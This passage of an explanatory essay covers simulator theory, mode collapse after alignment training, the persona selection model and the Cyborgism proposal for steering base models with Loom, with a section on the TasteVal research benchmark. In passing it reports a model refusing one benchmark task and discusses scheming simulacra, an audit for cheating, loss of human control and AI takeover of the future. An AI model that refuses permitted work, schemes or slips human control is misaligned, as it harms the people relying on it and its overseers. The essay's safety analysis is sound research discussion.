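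Conjecture's 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the model didn't show the same bias toward 97. It also revisited one of janus's examples, a story about a lawyer for Google's chatbot LaMDA in which the narrator kept walking out. Six of ten completions from the base model davinci also included a departure, although they were sampled at a low temperature, which favors likely endings.

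Commenters disputed how the follow-up measured collapse. It used the spread of next-token probabilities, but a model might vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. Later studies have used broader measures.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang et al., 2025) estimates the effective number of options a model has at each token, called the branching factor. The paper averages the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of its uncertainty) over the length of the output, then raises *e* to the result. A choice among four equally likely tokens gives a branching factor of 4. Billy's 60–40 choice gives 1.96, and a 99–1 choice gives 1.06. Over twenty choices, a branching factor of 1.96 allows for about 700,000 effectively different texts, and a factor of 1.06 allows for about three.

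They compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) summarizes their finding that base models start with many options, while alignment training sharply concentrates probability near the beginning of the output. Reasoning step by step extends the effect to later tokens. For a Loom user, the beginning is the worst place to lose options because every later branch depends on it.

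Variety of meaning shrinks as well. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models produce a wider range of meanings than smaller ones, but that further training reverses this trend. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) addresses the old argument about causes by following the open model family Olmo 3 through three lines of training, covering 13 models and 15 tasks. The same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used earlier, so neither RLHF nor fine-tuning alone is enough to explain the loss. The loss was also in the models' weights and didn't come from the step-by-step format of their answers.

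### Chatbots as simulated characters

The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* concludes that RLHF "foiled some of Janus' old frameworks". Developers were now rewarding models for keeping up one stable, helpful personality, whereas janus's theory described models trained only to predict. janus has since moved on to studying chat models, but the preface argues that base models still matter because developers build chatbots from them. A chatbot gets most of its knowledge from next-token training, and developers have to prompt the base model into playing an assistant before they can reward it for doing so well. The preface also praises the early work as good reading and as an example of learning about a system through long, direct use.

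The simulator account may also apply to chatbots. In *Janus Simulators*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten recalls assuming that ChatGPT was no longer a simulator and had become something like an oracle or a genie. The blogger's view changed after a remark by the writer nostalgebraist suggested that GPT was still simulating a character, which was now a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during next-token training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, chatbot users interact with something like a character in a story the model is writing. The paper surveys evidence from models' behavior, how models generalize, and studies of their internal workings.

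Their account keeps janus's distinction between the model and its characters but also compares the model to an actor or author. janus objected to this kind of comparison in 2022 because it implies that someone is behind the characters. The two accounts could lead to different expectations, since an author may have aims that none of the characters share.

It's also unclear how well either account holds up under much more reinforcement learning. A commenter on the persona selection model points to the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicts that scaling up this training will distort the model's existing persona rather than switch it to a new one. If so, knowing which character developers started with would be less useful for predicting how the model behaves.

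## Cyborgism and steering a model by selection

Nicholas Kees and janus published *Cyborgism* in February 2023, five months after "Simulators". OpenAI had recently announced a plan to hand more and more alignment research to language models, with people mostly overseeing it. Kees, who wrote the main text, wanted a way to use the same kind of model without turning it into an agent. Connor Leahy, who helped develop the idea at Conjecture, coined the name. A cyborg here is a person and a language model working together so closely that the model extends the person's thinking.

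The proposal is based on Kees's expectation that powerful autonomous agents will eventually take control of the long-term future away from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. Its aim is to get as much useful alignment research as possible out of language models before then, without making the takeover happen sooner.

### The case against automated research assistants

Kees thinks that plans for automated research assistants lack imagination because they put GPT into a job designed for a person, much as the first car makers took a horse-drawn carriage and put an engine where the horse had been. GPT does that job badly because it has no stable goal, does not stay coherent over long documents, has no information about its present situation beyond the prompt, and produces output that varies greatly in quality.

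Developers can try to train these faults away, but Kees thinks every repair also helps someone build a dangerous agent, which would need goals, coherence, a grip on reality and reliability too. The repaired assistant might also be useful only briefly. It is a poor substitute for a researcher until the repairs are finished, and Kees expects that by the time it transforms research, it will be close to a system that could threaten humanity.

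Kees objects that research into oracles and genies, which might look like a safe compromise, would supply missing capabilities that an agent also needs. A genie needs nearly all the skills of an agent and differs mainly in stopping to wait for its next order. A good oracle has to break questions into parts, reason at length without getting lost, and know the facts of the present world. Kees leaves open whether such systems would be safe to use.

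Kees would leave the base model as it is and have a person provide what it lacks. Each fault then has a use.

| Trait of a base model | Problem for an assistant | Use for a person who steers it |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of its own | Wanders off the task | Follows any line of thought without resisting |
| Limited context | Loses the thread | Can look at a problem afresh |
| No fixed situation or character | Doesn't know what is true now | Takes on many viewpoints and accepts impossible premises |
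| High variance | Often gives bad answers | Sometimes gives very good ones |

The last row depends on someone discarding the bad answers. Suppose one model always produces ideas rated 5 out of 10, while another produces ideas rated 2 nine times out of ten and 9 the rest of the time. The second model averages only 2.7, so it would make a worse assistant. But a person who reads ten of its ideas has a 65% chance of seeing a 9, which the first model never produces.

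### Why Loom was the prototype

Kees calls Loom the "prototypical" tool for this way of working for two reasons. First, people can supply the goals by pruning branches that go wrong and continuing the ones that suit their purpose. Second, they learn how the model behaves, because reading many sets of branches gives them a feel for how changing the prompt changes the text.

The plan was to build more tools of this kind and train alignment researchers to use them. One suggestion was to display how early in the network's layers a prediction had settled, which might show how easy the prediction was. In a passage marked as extremely speculative, Kees imagines future models personalized for each user, prompts that include recordings of brain activity, and groups of people who think together by sharing their models. Kees admits that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal.

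### How much a choice of branch can control

Kees writes that the human in a cyborg is "the only one steering". The model continues the text without preferring any outcome, so only the person's preferences connect one choice to the next. Each nudge has little effect by itself, but they add up when they are all in the same direction.

A person who chooses one of N equally likely branches supplies log₂ N bits of information, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question, so a choice among eight branches supplies 3 bits. Suppose each branch is a paragraph of 100 tokens, and each token is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely ones, which is 2 bits. Specifying the finished paragraph then takes about 200 bits, of which the person supplies 3, or 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but in the coloom test, drawing "working" as the first word settled 2.7 bits, nearly as much as a person settles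 by choosing among eight whole paragraphs.

By this measure, the model and its random draws determine almost everything. But most of those bits only distinguish between synonyms or settle details that the writer doesn't care about. If a property appears in 10% of samples, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Selecting for that property takes only 3.3 bits, but it may determine whether an argument addresses the right problem.

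Selecting for several properties at once is harder. If two independent properties each have a 10% chance of occurring, they occur together in 1% of samples, so 20 tries have only an 18% chance of producing a sample with both. janus noticed this limit in practice and reports being able to fix any variable in the text, but only a limited number at a time.

Selecting in stages takes far fewer attempts than selecting among finished texts. Suppose each paragraph of a five-paragraph text needs a different property, and each property appears in 10% of generated paragraphs. Regenerating the whole text each time would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, while selecting each paragraph before generating the next would take about ten tries per paragraph, or 50 paragraphs in all. The gain comes from selecting often rather than from the tree itself, since AI Dungeon's retry button already allowed selection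 at each stage.

A reader can't select text that the model almost never writes. If a property has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, 20 samples have a 0.002% chance of producing it. Selection also can't favor good samples over bad ones that the reader can't tell apart. If 10% of samples contain a sound argument and 30% contain a flawed one that looks just as good, the reader will choose a sound argument only a quarter of the time, however many branches there are. This is a serious limit for alignment research, where people often disagree about which arguments are sound. Pruning also can't remove an assumption that every branch shares, and after mode collapse the branches may share nearly everything.

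So a person can steer toward anything that varies between branches, as long as they can recognize it, but the model determines which branches are available. One commenter on the proposal wrote that the claim about human steering captures something important but is false without conditions. The commenter asked, among other things, about simulacra that pursue their own goals. A scheming character can push the story the same way in every branch even if the underlying model has no goals. The commenter still supported the project, partly because base models have absorbed human values from the text they learned to predict.

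### What janus got out of GPT-3

janus's own verdict, in the appendix to *Cyborgism*, is modest about direct benefits. GPT-3 hadn't been a massive direct help with alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research is hard. janus used it to draft forum posts from outlines, argue with simulated alignment researchers and generate imaginary comment sections for drafts. It had a knack for inventing elaborate alignment proposals, but janus found it not quite strong enough to be much use for formalizing ideas.

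janus also mentions a running joke with a collaborator, who would suggest an idea only to hear that GPT had already suggested it days or months earlier. janus says this was basically true. But a tree of thousands of pages contains a great many suggestions, and it is easy to spot the good ones after somebody else has had the same idea.

janus thinks the indirect benefits were much larger. In 2020 janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, about two years before the technique became widely known. janus also credits long, open-ended use with revealing odd behavior that other people would have missed, such as mode collapse. Later studies bear that example out. A further benefit was practice, since janus expected the skill of steering GPT-3 to carry over to stronger models.

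All this is one user's testimony, with no comparison to someone who spent as many hours with GPT-3 in an ordinary text box. Such a person might have learned just as much. janus says that other heavy users also knew about chain-of-thought prompting early on, which suggests that the time spent with the model mattered more than the branching.

### Control and side effects

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control of the cyborg they become part of. Someone replied that this was critical and that keeping the human fully in control was the whole point. They also asked whether cyborgs were any more worrying than other systems that include a human, which doesn't answer Krueger's objection. The proposal itself lists making intuitions about agency more precise as future work.

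Another commenter expected a failure to look more like a new set of goals that neither person nor machine had alone than like a struggle between them. For example, a writer who always continues the most striking branch might, after fifty choices, end up defending a position that neither the writer nor the model started with. The commenter thought this problem was easier in some ways than aligning an autonomous AI, because it would develop gradually. The human slows the system down, which limits both its usefulness and the damage it can do.

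Kees worries most that the tools would also help capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Kees describes capabilities research as driven by quick trial and error, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical, so some tools might help one much more than the other. The proposed precautions include avoiding public demonstrations, making tools that don't work straight out of the box and, if necessary, keeping the code closed. But Kees concedes that such barriers would probably work worst for the most successful methods. Anyone could install a version of Loom, so secrecy did little to contain the basic technique.

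Loom could also lead to agents more directly. Each choice in Loom records a preferred continuation beside its rejected siblings, and developers use comparisons of this kind to train assistants. Kees warns that people will be tempted to collect data on human steering in order to automate it. Yet the programme would have produced such data itself, since Kees also suggests training models on records of people steering them, and janus's list of desired improvements includes collecting human feedback and training on it.

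Immersion carries psychological risks too. Flipnash, a LessWrong user, had done something similar to janus, using the version-control program git to track branches, but then shelved it. Flipnash described losing the sense of a barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text, so that a character's words could hurt, and warned about lost sleep and about models that continue a despairing train of thought. janus had felt the same closeness and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but advised that only psychologically resilient people should work this way. These are personal reports, so nobody knows how common such harm is, but a better tool could plausibly make it worse, since the designers want to increase that closeness.

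### The human bottleneck

A commenter who disagreed with the proposal cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a tool speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even with an infinitely fast tool, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), because someone still has to do the rest of the work at the old speed. The commenter assumed the human would do the rest, and would have been very surprised if cyborgism improved research rates by even 50%. By the formula, a 50% gain requires the tool to take over at least a third of the work. That is a large share for Loom, because its users still have to read all the candidates.

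Another commenter accepted that agents would eventually win but wanted to keep humans in the loop for as long as possible. The formula describes doing the same work faster, but Kees mainly hoped that people and simulators together could do kinds of thinking that neither could do before.

Research agents are now good enough to compare with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. If that expert needed 40 hours to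 reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its score comes from the other seven. Its runs cost $282 on average. The experts' runs used more computing time and cost $9,123 on average, including their pay, which is about 32 times as much. These results make the bottleneck objection much stronger.

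However, the experts weren't cyborgs, because the rules barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and none of them steered a base model. A closer test of Kees's idea would have a person choose among experiments that a model proposed. That person might add something, because in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A human advantage in novelty seems less likely, since Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the experts' submissions or in the 540 model submissions they classified.

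The tasks also have quick, clear scores, while much alignment research has no agreed score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. TasteVal also gives researchers the problem, so it doesn't measure how well they can choose one worth solving.

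Most importantly for cyborgism, TasteVal measures research efficiency, not whether it is safe to delegate research. The closest it comes to measuring safety is an audit for cheating, which found none in the final submissions from Opus 5.5. But the auditor was also based on Opus 5.5, and the researchers checked by hand only the submissions it flagged. Kees warned that agents would become really useful at about the time they became dangerous, not that they would stay worse than people at research. An efficiency score is evidence only about their usefulness.

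### What became of the programme

AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for people entering AI safety, included work on cyborgism in 2023. That May, ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees published an introductory guide, "The Compleat Cybornaut". It describes cyborgism and simulator theory up to early 2023 as mostly theoretical speculation, though informed by a lot of practical use, and says the AI Safety Camp team wanted to give them a slightly firmer basis.

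The guide notes that some tasks tolerate variance better than others. A story can absorb an odd turn, but one false claim in a scientific paper can lead the model to continue with equally bad science. This is a drawback for a method meant to speed up research, though the guide suggests that fuzzier subjects such as moral philosophy may be more forgiving. One approach from the camp was to generate five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three once the text was well under way. Another suggestion was to explore with a base model and then develop the best branches with a tuned one. This was a compromise, since the original proposal had wanted to avoid tuned models.

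Kees published "Pantheon Interface" with Sofia Vanhanen in July 2024, but cyborgism became less visible as a research agenda. In November 2023, an annual review of AI safety research listed it as one way to have AI solve alignment. Two years later, in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the entry on using existing models to align later ones listed work on debate between AIs and on automated research, but not cyborgism. Jacques Thibodeau, who had given feedback on drafts of the cyborgism proposal, co-wrote one of the listed works, "Automating AI Safety".

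The omission is only weak evidence of decline, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and concentrated on papers and blog posts, while Kees and janus had organized their community on a Discord server. Arb Research also describes an agenda called "Scientist AI", whose supporters want to speed up science with powerful models that have no goals. This overlaps with Kees's hope for useful AI that isn't an agent, but supporters of Scientist AI want to develop new systems for the purpose.

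On LessWrong, the topic page for *Cyborgism* is still a stub, although new posts were linking to the proposal as late as April 2026. The word's meaning has also changed. When a commenter in early 2026 described a post about language models as a summary of cyborgism views, another replied that the label might fit socially but not by topic.
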